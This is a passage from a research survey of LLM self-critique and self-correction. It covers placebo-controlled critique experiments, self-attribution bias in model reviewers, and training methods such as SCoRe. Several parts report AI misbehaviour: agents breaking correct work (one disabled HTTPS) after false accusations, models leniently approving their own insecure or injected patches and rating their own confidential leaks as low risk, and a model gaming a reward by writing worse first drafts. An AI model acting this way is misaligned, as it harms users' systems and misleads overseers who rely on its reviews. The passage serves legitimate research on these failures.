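İşcan (2026), in *Form, Not Content?*, found that including information about earlier errors in the prompt helped small programming models no more than a placebo that kept the prompt's structure but removed the relevant content. The experiment covered 40 programming cases that had resisted earlier attempts. Each condition allowed four attempts per case, and a case counted as solved if any attempt passed a set of tests. The models solved 10 cases with the error information and 12 with the placebo.

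İşcan decided in advance to credit the error information only if it beat a baseline without it and then also beat the placebo. It did not meet this standard, but that does not prove that error information and placebos are equally useful. With 40 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters may be too weak to use the information.

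#### Placebos in training

Kapusuzoglu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement*, tested placebos during training. A small student model answered a problem, and a stronger teacher model criticised the answer and wrote a better one. The student then learned to produce the teacher's answer from the problem, its own answer and the critique. In the final tests, it received only the problem.

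Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained versions of the student on about 10,000 problems, varying only the critiques and keeping the student's answers and the teacher's improved answers the same.

| Critique during training | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific and relevant | 55.5% | 31.7% | 12.2% |
| Generic | 54.0% | 26.7% | 7.8% |
| Specific but from another problem | 53.3% | 18.3% | 6.7% |

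Relevant critiques produced the highest scores on all three benchmarks, with the largest gaps on the harder competition problems in AMC23 and AIME24. Those two sets are small, so the consistent ranking across benchmarks is better evidence than any single gap. AIME24 has 30 problems, and the 4.4-point lead over generic critiques, averaged over three training runs, amounts to little more than one problem.

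The results show that a student model can learn from the content of a good critique. But a stronger model wrote the critiques, and the tests didn't include them, so the results don't establish that a model's own critiques improve its drafts.

Both experiments also show that a critique of the wrong draft does worse than a neutral control. In Kim's experiment it helped less than no critique, and in Kapusuzoglu's it did worse than generic text. Comparing the real critique only with a mismatched one would therefore exaggerate the real critique's benefit. On AMC23, relevant critiques beat mismatched ones by 13.4 points but generic ones by only 5.0.

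### When a good critique produces a poor revision

If a critique improves the response no more than a placebo does, the critique may have been wrong, or the reviser may have been unable to follow it. Kim and colleagues separate these cases by scoring the quality of the critique, how well the revision carries it out (adherence), and how much the response improves (gain). A judge rates the critique's quality without seeing the revision.

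The experiment measured critique quality, adherence and gain on 1,000 writing tasks. With the draft and reviser fixed, a larger critic always scored higher on critique quality, by 0.10 to 0.33 on a ten-point scale. But the revisions hardly benefited, as adherence fell in two of the five comparisons and barely rose in the others, and gain increased by at most 0.15. Using a larger reviser with the same critique increased adherence by 1.0 to 1.8 and gain by 0.31 to 0.56.

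In one example, a martial-arts story, the smaller critic proposed local changes, such as adding a former rival and giving the mentor a stronger role, and the reviser made most of them. The larger critic proposed a redesign that connected the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax and the ending. Its critique scored higher for quality (9.00 against 8.33), but adherence was lower (3.50 against 8.75) because the reviser carried out only isolated parts of the redesign.

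A better critique can be less useful to some revisers, as detailed feedback was to GPT-4 in Mystery Blocksworld. Bai's large models, by contrast, wrote good revisions after poor critiques. In cases like theirs, a high gain from revision is no reason to trust the critique.

These scores alone cannot show that the critique causes the improvement. A larger reviser probably writes better even without a critique, so some of its extra gain may not come from the feedback. Adherence might also be high because the reviser would have made the same changes anyway. Both scores need a comparison with the same reviser working without the critique.

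### A revision stage that changed nothing

Sometimes the review step cannot have caused an improvement because it never touched the relevant part of the draft. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *More Criticism Does Not Make a Better Review*, studied systems that review scientific papers. Each system lists concerns about a paper, and a revision stage should then drop or narrow those the evidence does not support.

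In an earlier system, the revision stage changed none of the initial concerns across 320 papers because of how the software was designed. The stage only revisited concerns that had already been provisionally supported, narrowed or rejected, and 96.3% of concerns in the initial reviews had not been, so a better critic would not have fixed the problem.

Their new system, EquiReview-R, checks each open concern against the paper before searching for more. If a concern is that test data influenced the choice of a model, the system finds the paper's explanation of that choice and checks whether the test labels played a part. It then keeps, narrows or removes the concern.

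This takes about three times as many model calls as the baseline reviewer. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a second baseline that used the extra computation to look for more problems. They tested all three versions on 271 new papers.

| System | Calls per paper | Reviews with a major unsupported criticism | Reviews with a major omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.0 | 15.5% | 14.4% |
| Baseline with extra computation | 23.7 | 17.3% | 13.7% |
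| EquiReview-R | 23.5 | 8.1% | 12.5% |

Extra computation alone did not reduce unsupported criticism. Removing the evidence check from EquiReview-R raised the rate from 8.1% to 14.2%, which is further evidence that the check caused most of the improvement.

A reviewer could also avoid unsupported criticism by saying less. To test for this, Zhang and colleagues used pairs of cases, one with a seeded error and one without. EquiReview-R found 95.8% of the seeded errors and raised false concerns in 3.3% of the clean cases. The baseline with extra computation found 96.7% but raised false concerns in 10.8%. EquiReview-R had therefore become more selective while still finding almost as many errors. The judges in the main comparison were all GPT-5.6 models, so they may share mistakes about which criticisms are justified.

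### False accusations

A critique can change the output a lot and still be worthless. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks in which an agent's finished work was correct, but a later message or file wrongly blamed it for a problem. The agent could access evidence that supported the work, but not the facts that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

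In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a website's approved security certificate for a mismatch. GPT-5.6 Sol identified that there was no replacement and that removing the certificate's configuration would disable secure connections. It removed the configuration anyway, which took the site off HTTPS. Three other models kept the configuration and asked the certificate provider to check.

Across 14 models, agents damaged correct work in 12.5% (Claude Sonnet 5) to 60.1% (MiniMax-M2.7) of runs. Stronger models often did so after finding evidence that should have stopped them. Claude Opus 5 damaged correct work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of these it had already made full use of the available evidence.

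Recent checking did not protect the work much either. Agents were about 7 percentage points less likely to use evidence to resist the accusation when they had just built and verified the work themselves than when they had inherited it with saved evidence. But the average damage was slightly lower for new work, so the two measures conflict on whether it is more vulnerable.

Every damaging change in this experiment was a breakage. A change therefore does not show that a critique is useful, even when the critique clearly prompted it.

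The rates don't transfer directly to self-review, since most of the accusations came from other people or from the agent's surroundings. The accusations were also all false, so an agent that ignored every complaint would have scored perfectly on avoiding damage. Distinguishing good judgement from stubbornness would require true accusations too.

As a remedy, Mao and colleagues told agents to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work. This cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3. But the test included no true accusations, so it doesn't show how often the rule would also prevent a necessary repair.

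### The combination that would settle causation

A decisive experiment would start with one set of drafts, some right and some wrong, and have the same model revise every draft under each condition, regardless of whether an answer key or the model itself marks the draft correct. The first prompt would include every requirement that appears in the review. The experiment would then compare the real critique with four alternatives.

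| Alternative to the real critique | What the critique shows by doing better |
|---|---|
| Revision with no critique | The gain is more than the effect of another pass |
| A generic critique | The gain is more than the effect of being asked to improve |
| A critique of another draft | The feedback has to match the draft |
| Independent attempts at equal cost | The review is a better use of the computation |

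If the real critique beat the no-critique, generic and mismatched conditions, that would be strong evidence that its content caused the improvement. Comparing it with independent attempts shows whether the review is worth the computation it uses. A critique could cause a gain of 2 points and still be a poor choice if a majority vote with the same computation would gain 5.

The experiment should also include false critiques of correct drafts and true critiques of incorrect ones. A useful reviser would act on the true critiques and ignore the false ones. If it followed both equally, the pipeline's benefit would depend entirely on how often the critic was right.

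Reasoning models complicate the no-critique condition because they may criticise the draft in their own reasoning before they rewrite it. If a written critique then adds nothing, the model may have produced an equivalent one itself. Researchers could test this by also limiting how much the model reasons during revision. If the written critique helps only under that limit, it replaces criticism that the model can otherwise produce in its own reasoning.

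Kim and colleagues come closest to this design because they used all three controls on the content of the critique. They did not compare revision with independent attempts that used equal compute, or give the reviser deliberately false critiques. Mirzaei measured compute carefully but did not vary the content of the critique. The evidence that a specific critique can improve a draft is therefore good for one trained critic on writing tasks, but much weaker for a model that reviews its own reasoning without special training.

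## Whether models go easier on work presented as their own

A model may approve too many of its own drafts because it has the same blind spots when reviewing as when writing, which probably explains the results of Jin and colleagues. Another possible cause is self-preference, where the model favors text in its own style. A third, self-attribution bias, depends only on how the draft is presented. If a model rates a piece of code higher when it appears as the model's own earlier message than when a user pastes it in, neither style nor blind spots can explain the difference, because the code and the reviewer are the same both times.

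Self-preference is hard to isolate because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones, or it may be guessing because it can't tell which answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduced four well-known studies and attributed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference to the judge models' uncertainty.

### One patch in three formats

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge work in three formats:

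- Same turn: the model writes the work and rates it in a single response.
- Previous turn: the work appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Fresh context: the work appears in a user's message in a new conversation, with nothing to suggest that the reviewer wrote it.

In one experiment, the models wrote patches (code changes) for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, then rated how correct the patches were. The benchmark's tests showed which patches worked.

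Khullar and colleagues measured the quality of these ratings with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three working patches get ratings of 9, 8 and 6, and two faulty ones get 7 and 3. The working patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random ratings would give about 0.5.

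Adding a point to all five ratings would leave the AUROC unchanged, but adding a point only to the faulty patches' ratings would cut it to 0.75. A fall in AUROC therefore means the reviewer has become worse at telling good work from bad, not just more generous. The table shows results for patches that GPT-5 wrote.

| Reviewer | Format | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Fresh context | 0.99 |
| GPT-5 | Previous turn | 0.92 |
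| GPT-5 | Same turn | 0.89 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Previous turn | 0.99 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Same turn | 0.99 |

In a fresh context, GPT-5 ranked about one pair in 100 the wrong way round. When it gave its rating in the same response as the patch, it misranked about 11 in 100, mainly because its ratings of faulty patches went up. A stricter threshold could have undone the leniency that Mazaheri and Mazaheri found, but it can't fully repair GPT-5's ratings, because it would also reject more of the working patches.

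In another experiment, on security, Khullar and colleagues put instructions in code comments to do something unsafe, such as building a database query in a way that lets an attacker alter it. They kept only the patches that followed these instructions. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve such a patch when the format implied that they had written it. These were all false approvals, since every patch was insecure. The experiment did not test whether models also approved secure patches more often.

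In a simulation of office email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but as 0 when the leak was presented as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Giving Claude Sonnet 4 more room to reason did not consistently reduce the bias.

### Why a reviewer can test well and perform worse in use

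Claude Sonnet 4's AUROC on GPT-5's patches was 0.99 even in the formats that implied Claude had written them. Khullar and colleagues found the same pattern in other pairs of models. These formats raised ratings most when a model judged its own patches, and often hardly changed them when it judged another model's. The bias in coding therefore depends on the model having written the work as well as on the format, perhaps because the model can recognise its own output.

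Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples written by people or other models, which can overstate how well it judges its own work. Suppose a team puts such examples into the same format that its pipeline uses and measures an AUROC of 0.99. In use, the reviewer judges patches it has just written, and its AUROC could be 0.89. If the team chose its approval threshold using the fixed examples, more faulty patches will get through than it expects. A realistic test has to use work that the reviewer has just produced.

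The pattern varied outside coding. In risky computer-use scenarios, models underrated the risk of actions that were attributed to them but that they had not generated. Seven of the ten models judged essays by other authors more harshly, on average, when the essays were presented as the model's own.

Developers have a practical reason to use the riskier formats, because a follow-up question in the same conversation is easy to add and lets the model reuse its earlier computation. Moving the work to a new conversation takes more effort and computation but removes the cue that the model wrote it.

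### When the prompt names the author

Telling a model who wrote the work had little effect in Khullar's experiments. The patch stayed in a user's message while the prompt attributed it to the reviewing model, to another model or to nobody. Across these attributions, a model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. A test that only adds "you wrote this" to the prompt could therefore miss most of the bias.

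Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found a clearer effect of labels. To remove style from the comparison, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, then rate the selections for qualities such as originality and coherence. Without labels, the models showed no sign of self-preference after the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

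All ten judges gave higher ratings to a selection labelled "your own" than to one labelled as coming from "another language model". The average gap was about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of who had actually made the selection. That is about 7% of the scale's range, while half a point on Khullar's scale is about 5%. The two results are therefore similar in size, and both suggest that the stated author has a modest effect on ratings.

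*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger effect. Gemma 3 12B answered two-option questions about the latitude of cities, then had a chance to change its answer, in some cases after advice from a fictitious second model. It changed 13.1% of its answers when it could see them and 32.5% when "xx" replaced them. When the prompt attributed the visible answer to a different model, the rate was 33.2%, about the same as with a hidden answer. The model was therefore sticking to its own answer, not to any answer it could see.

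Labeling work as a model's own may matter more when the model has little other evidence to judge it by. An insecure patch contains evidence of the problem, but a model that is unsure of a city's latitude can't work it out from the question. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models abandoned their answers an average of 7.1 percentage points more often when told that a counterargument was their own earlier output. A model reviewing its own draft may likewise give extra weight to its own critique, which would work against the draft.

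### The self-correction blind spot

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models correct an inserted error more readily in a user's message than in their own. In the simplest case, a user asks for 1 + 1, and the model continues an answer that already begins with "The answer is 3." In the comparison, the model replies to a user's message that contains both the question and the wrong answer.

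Tsui defines the self-correction blind spot as

1 − (accuracy after an error in the model's own turn / accuracy after the same error in the user's turn).

On very easy questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached the right answer 99.7% of the time when the error was in the user's message and 42.7% of the time when it was in its own message. This relative drop in accuracy, called the blind spot, is about 57% (1 − 0.427/0.997). The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models without reasoning training. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own messages.

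The models had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake raised their average accuracy on school maths problems from 18.3% to 79.6%, close to the 88.1% they reached when the error was in the user's message. Tsui also altered the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B to resemble the activity that follows an error in a user's message. This raised its accuracy on the same set of problems from 1.9% to 25.8%, while a random change of the same size had no effect.

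Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about self-review. Nobody asked the model to check its work, so when it stopped after "The answer is 3.", it failed to volunteer a correction rather than approving a wrong answer. The errors were also seeded, not written by the model in either condition, so Tsui limits the claim to "conversational role rather than authorship". When Tsui put three smaller models' own mistakes in a user's message, the models corrected only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so changing the speaker may get a model to correct only a small share of its real errors.

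Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, added an explicit request to audit the reasoning. They inserted a false claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into an agent's thoughts and kept the tasks on which the agent then failed to correct it. When the same claim also appeared in a user's message, a tool's output or a block of stored memory, agents explicitly rejected it more often in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task, by 23 to 93 percentage points.

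Part of this increase came from making the claim easier to single out. On maths problems, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 16.7% of the claims when they appeared only in its thoughts, 40.0% when a copy was placed between plain markers, and 70.0% when the copy was presented as stored memory. Repeating a claim within the agent's thoughts barely raised the rejection rate. Each result comes from only about 30 tasks, but several of the differences are very large.

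The accuracy of the final answers did not reliably change. Agents had often recalculated the correct value without mentioning the false one. Someone who read only their critiques would think the review had missed the error, even though the answer was right. Leaving the error unmentioned is still a problem in a pipeline that passes on the reasoning as well as the answer, because the false step stays in the record.

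### Reviewing in a new session

A simple response to self-attribution bias is to paste the draft into a new session. Song (2026) tested this in *Cross-Context Review* with Claude Opus 4.6 on 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts), each with five seeded errors. The table gives, for each kind of review, the share of seeded errors found, the share of reported problems that matched a seeded error, and F1, which combines the two.

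| Review | Errors found | Reports that matched | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, draft only | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |
| Same session, first review | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| New session, draft and original request | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |

A review in a new session was clearly better than a second review in the old session, but not significantly better than a single review in the old session. The single review found slightly more of the errors. These results support using a new session for a second review, but they do not show that a new session improves a first review.

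The first version of Song's paper reported that reviewing in a new session had a clear advantage over all three alternatives. Song later found that 92% of the findings in one run of same-session reviews appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. Song excluded the run because those findings might not have been the model's own output. The new session's advantage was significant over all three alternatives only when that run was included, so the broader claim depended on doubtful data.

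The two conditions also differed in language. The same-session reviews were in Korean and the new-session reviews in English, while the scoring program compared both with Korean descriptions of the errors. In a follow-up, *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), Song points out that a reviewer given only the draft in a new session also lacks the original request. The errors were also seeded rather than made by the model as it wrote. If self-attribution bias is strongest for a model's own work, as Khullar's results suggest, the experiment could have understated the benefit of a new session.

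### Evidence that authors accept corrections

In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, Guey and Bougault (2026) tested whether models resist valid corrections to their own drafts. Four mid-range models wrote drafts that broke a checkable instruction, such as a request to use only capital letters. A program confirmed that a proposed edit fixed the fault without breaking another instruction. The model that wrote the draft then accepted or rejected the edit in its original conversation, while a model from a different family judged the same edit in a new conversation.

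Across 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits, and the other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 percentage points fewer rejections by the models that wrote the drafts to 2.7 points more. This is evidence against a large tendency for models to defend their own drafts, at least for these models on simple tasks.

The choice of comparison model makes the result less certain. The four author models each rejected between 13.7% and 17.5% of the edits, while the outside models judging the same drafts rejected between 8.8% and 43.6%. Strict outside reviewers could have hidden some reluctance among the author models to accept edits. Having the same model judge each edit in both the original conversation and a new one would have removed this problem.

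These results are compatible with Khullar's because the tasks differ. Guey and Bougault showed the author a specific, correct edit, while Khullar's reviewers had to notice the fault themselves. A model could overlook problems in its own work and still accept a good repair. Guey and Bougault's experiment also contained no harmful edits, so an author that accepted every suggestion would have looked ideal.

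A model may reject good feedback for reasons other than authorship. *Feedback Friction* (2025) found that models often fail to use outside feedback fully, and ruled out several explanations, including the model's confidence and the complexity of the reasoning. Showing that a model ignores corrections to its own draft therefore doesn't establish that it favors its own work, because it might ignore corrections just as often when revising someone else's draft.

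### Separating authorship from length and format

Moving a draft to a new session usually removes a long conversation as well as the signs of authorship. Song estimates that a typical production session contains more than 50,000 tokens, compared with about 5,000 for a review of the draft alone. A model may find errors more easily in the new session just because there is less text.

A wrong draft can also do harm regardless of who wrote it. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that a wrong draft could keep misleading a model's reasoning even after the model had correctly judged it wrong. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models wrote questions to check a solution and answered them without the solution in view. This improved informedness by only about 4 percentage points over checking with the full solution in view.

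Researchers could separate these causes by having two equally capable models review both their own and each other's drafts. The baseline would be a review by the model that did not write the draft, with the draft given in a user's message in a new session. The table shows where each cause would make the review worse than this baseline.

| Cause | Another model's draft in the reviewer's own turn | Own draft in a user's message | Own draft in a user's message after long, unrelated text |
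|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational format | Worse | No change | No change |
| Context length | No change | No change | Worse |
| Authorship alone | No change | Worse | Worse |
| Authorship and format together | No change | No change | No change |

If the problem requires both authorship and format, reviews would get worse only when the model's own draft appears in its own turn. Khullar's coding results mostly fit this pattern, but the conversations were short, so they do not show how much a long working session would add to the bias. Shared blind spots would produce the same pattern as authorship alone, because the model would still have them when reviewing its draft in a new session.

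A test would have to keep the request, language and instructions the same in every condition and use drafts that contain the models' natural errors. Adding and removing a sentence that names the author would then show whether a label has any effect beyond that of the format.

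## Whether training makes models correct themselves

Few of the models described so far were trained to review their own drafts. Such training can help, but it can also produce a model that rubber-stamps them. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) accidentally trained such a model before developing a method that worked, as they describe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*.

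### A second pass that changed no answer's correctness

Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 500 maths problems and then had a chance to correct each answer, with no hint of whether it was right. Without special training, it changed far more right answers to wrong ones than it corrected. Kumar and colleagues then tried supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate examples, and built the examples from the model's own answers in two ways. STaR kept only the cases where the model had turned a wrong answer into a right one. Pair-SFT placed a right answer after a wrong one to the same problem, as if the second corrected the first. They also tried adding examples in which both answers were right, to discourage needless changes.

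The table gives repairs and breakages as shares of all problems.

| Fine-tuning | Right before review | Right after review | Repairs | Breakages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Pair-SFT | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

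In the last row, 45% of the drafts were wrong and the second pass corrected none of them. The right-to-right examples had taught the model to copy its first answer. Fine-tuning rewards resemblance to the examples, and copying produces that resemblance whether or not the model has detected an error.

Unchanged accuracy could also mean that a model rewrites its answers without affecting whether they are right. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues measured the edit distance between each model's two answers, divided by their combined length. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its answer, while the fine-tuned models often made no edits at all. Kumar and colleagues call this "behaviour collapse", in which the model learns to give its best answer first and then not change it.

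A second problem with fine-tuning was that the errors in the examples came from the original model, and a model makes different errors after training. As Pair-SFT training continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old drafts but worse at correcting its own new ones. On code, Pair-SFT similarly raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing another model's programs from 47.3% to 59.8%, but when the model reviewed its own programs on a different benchmark, accuracy fell from 56.1% to 54.3%. A developer who tested only on stored drafts would have missed these declines.

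### Rewarding progress

Reinforcement learning avoids the mismatch between training drafts and the model's own drafts because the model practises on drafts it has just written. But ordinary reinforcement learning also failed to teach self-correction. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded correct second answers, both first and second answers improved, but the gap between them did not widen, and the model soon stopped changing most of its answers. A model can earn the same reward on the training problems by learning to correct a draft or by learning to solve the problem the first time and repeat the solution, so the reward does not favour learning to correct.

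Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. The first rewards right second answers but penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The drafts therefore keep most of their errors, and the model can earn more only by improving the second answer. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus for progress to the second:

bonus = α × (second score − first score),

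where a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and α is a positive constant. If α is 2, the second answer earns 3 for a repair, 1 for keeping a right answer, 0 for leaving a wrong answer wrong, and −2 for a breakage.

After SCoRe training, Gemini 1.5 Flash got 60.0% of the maths problems right at first and 64.4% after review. It repaired a wrong answer on 5.8% of problems and broke a correct one on 1.4%. Review had lowered accuracy by 11.2 points before training and now raised it by 4.4. Of that 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from fewer breakages and only 1.2 from extra repairs. On maths, the model mainly became better at leaving correct answers alone, and it still repaired only 14.5% of its wrong drafts.

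Results were better on programming. On the HumanEval benchmark, SCoRe training slightly lowered the accuracy of Gemini 1.0 Pro's first answers, from 53.7% to 52.4%, but review then raised it to 64.6%. The model fixed wrong answers on 15.2% of problems. SCoRe also did well on maths when compared with a baseline that used the same compute. Voting over 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while generating fewer answers and correcting each one once raised it by 10.5 points.

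Removing the first stage cut the gain from review on maths from 4.4 points to 2.2, and removing the bonus cut it to 2.6. Each difference is about ten problems, so it is hard to say how much each part matters. *MM-ReCoder* (2026) reports the same collapse in a model trained to write code that reproduces a chart. Under one form of reinforcement learning, the model repeated its first program in 46.9% of cases and improved only 3.4% of the charts. The remedy was again to train the second answer first and then both answers.

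### Small models that hardly edit

A model may also leave its work unedited before it is trained to correct itself. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (Cho, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examined cases where a model's second program was wrong. Llama-3.2-1B had made no edits in 99% of these cases. Qwen2.5-1.5B had made almost none in 93%, compared with 32% for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

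When Cho and colleagues tried SCoRe's first stage on small models, the models' second answers nearly copied their first, and the reward fell to zero. They explain that training cannot change one answer without the other when the two are nearly the same, so the penalty for changing the first answer also keeps the second from changing.

Their alternative drops the penalty and gives partial credit for each test that a program passes. When the model gives two answers, the total reward is the second answer's score minus half the first answer's score. After training with this reward, Qwen2.5-1.5B repaired its program on 11.0% of problems and broke it on 1.8%, which raised accuracy from 45.0% on the first answer to 54.2% on the second.

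Cho and colleagues tried subtracting the whole first score, but the model increased its reward by writing worse first programs. A large improvement between drafts can therefore result from bad first drafts. Comparing first-answer accuracy before and after training checks for this. Before any of this training, Qwen solved 43.8% of the problems at the first attempt with three worked examples in its prompt, so weaker first drafts do not explain its gain.

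Training can also fail by making a model attempt more corrections without making each attempt more likely to help. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) altered models' internal activity to push their answers off topic. Researchers then fine-tuned a model on examples that start off topic, admit the mistake and recover. With more of these examples in training, the model tried again more often, but the share of attempts that improved the answer stayed flat. Counting phrases such as "Wait, that's not right" would therefore have given a misleading impression of steady progress.

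### What reasoning models do after a first answer

Reasoning models often write such phrases. Kang and colleagues examined what follows the first candidate answer in 3,427 solutions from each of eight models, on five sets of maths problems. Another model marked every line that stated a candidate answer, and people judged 94% of a sample of these marks correct. The researchers counted each passage between two consecutive candidate answers as one reflection.

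More than 90% of the reflections confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The reflections used many tokens for a small gain in accuracy. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, where they had more errors to find.

The 2% figure understates how often reflection corrects answers, because it counts reflections, not problems. Suppose a model reflects five times on every problem and corrects its answer once on every tenth problem. Only 2% of its reflections are corrective, but it has corrected 10% of its answers.

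Stopping the model early is a more direct test. When Kang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B's reasoning at the first candidate answer, it used 29.9% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. Reflection therefore reduced the error rate by about a fifth, from 19.1% to 15.3%. Some of that difference may come from the stopping program, which could have treated an intermediate result as an answer.

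A good reviewer confirms right answers, so confirmation isn't a fault in itself. The suspicious cases are the wrong answers that survive, and Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found many of them in *FoE*. They tested five open models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, comparing the first complete solution in a model's reasoning with the alternatives it tried later. Their figures imply that the later solutions corrected only about 1% to 8% of wrong first ones.

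Jiang and colleagues also found more breakages than repairs for every model on both sets of questions, whereas all of Kang's models gained from reflection. The two studies may have counted different things. If a model tries a wrong alternative and then returns to its first answer, that would look like a breakage when comparing solutions but a confirmation when comparing final answers.

In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the checks that come after a full answer look weakest. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five wrong answers at this stage, and all five corrections were to the formatting. QwQ, another open reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

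Chen and colleagues then took 62 cases in which these models had failed to correct themselves, cut the reasoning off after the first wrong answer, and told the model to work out what had caused the error and change its approach. It reached the right answer in 43 of them. The models evidently had some ability to correct errors that their usual checks did not use. But all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, so the test could not show whether the new instructions would also lead the model to change correct answers to wrong ones. Measuring how much the instructions contributed would also require a comparison with plain retries.

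### Why reflective examples improve the first answer

Training on reflective text makes models better, which is odd if reflection changes so little. Kang and colleagues investigated this by fine-tuning Llama3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on solutions from stronger models. To vary the amount of reflection, they took solutions that stated the right answer more than six times and made six training sets, cutting the solutions off after the first statement of the answer in one set, after the second in the next, and so on up to the sixth. Each set had 28 million tokens, so the most reflective set covered about half as many problems as the least reflective one.

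Models trained on the most reflective set were on average 4.05 points more accurate than those trained on the least reflective set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points. Reflection after the first answer contributed the other 0.3, although the models used an extra 5,636 tokens per problem for it. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer examples showed the models several routes to the same answer, which helped them solve new problems.

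Those examples mostly repeated a right answer, so they gave the models few corrections to learn from. A second experiment varied the share of examples containing a real correction, from 0% to 100%, and found almost no difference in how often the models corrected themselves. After a wrong candidate answer, Llama's next answer was right 5.0% of the time when no examples contained a correction and 5.3% when all of them did.

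Kumar's work suggests that this happened because the students were learning to imitate corrections of another model's errors rather than their own. Reinforcement learning would remove that mismatch, but it did little better in the two cases that Kang and colleagues examined. It raised the accuracy of first answers by 7.7 points in a 7-billion-parameter model and by 4.6 in a 32-billion-parameter one, while the contribution of reflection grew by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Standard reinforcement learning rewards a correct final answer but, unlike SCoRe, gives no extra reward for reaching it through a correction.

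Training a model to check its solutions can also make it better at solving problems. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained models only to judge their own solutions. On six maths benchmarks, these models did about as well as models trained to solve problems, and sometimes better, with shorter reasoning. A training method can therefore be worth using even if the model's later reviews are still close to a rubber stamp.

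### Checks on the way to an answer

Kang's measurements start at the first candidate answer, so they miss any error that the model catches before then. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied checks made before that point, such as redoing a sum or testing whether a value meets a condition, and used GPT-5 to classify the steps in the models' reasoning. Between 85% and 95% of Qwen3-8B's checks on earlier results merely confirmed them.

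The remaining checks matter more than their number suggests, because one wrong intermediate result can make every later step wrong. Whenever a model began a check, Long and colleagues interrupted it by inserting a sentence saying that the result needed no further checking. Average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three models, and the reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter.

They also tried interrupting only the checks that looked unnecessary. Their program searched a store of 10,000 past checks for the 30 most similar ones and interrupted the current check if more than 80% of those had found nothing wrong. Average accuracy rose by about half a point for two models and fell by 0.9 points for the third, with savings of 8% to 9%. Many checks are therefore dispensable, but identifying them requires some information about each check. The proportion of dispensable checks also varies with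 the sample, and about 30% of the checks in the store had found or corrected an error.

Jiang and colleagues offer further evidence that a model corrects itself best before it has settled on an answer. They inserted a prompt into Qwen3-8B's reasoning to signal that it contained an error. The model fixed the error 67.1% of the time during its first solution, but only about 5% of the time during later solutions, when it mostly reworded the same faulty logic or left the error uncorrected. Because the prompt told the model that something was wrong, these figures measure its ability to repair errors and provide little evidence about whether it would have noticed them.

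#### Changes of approach

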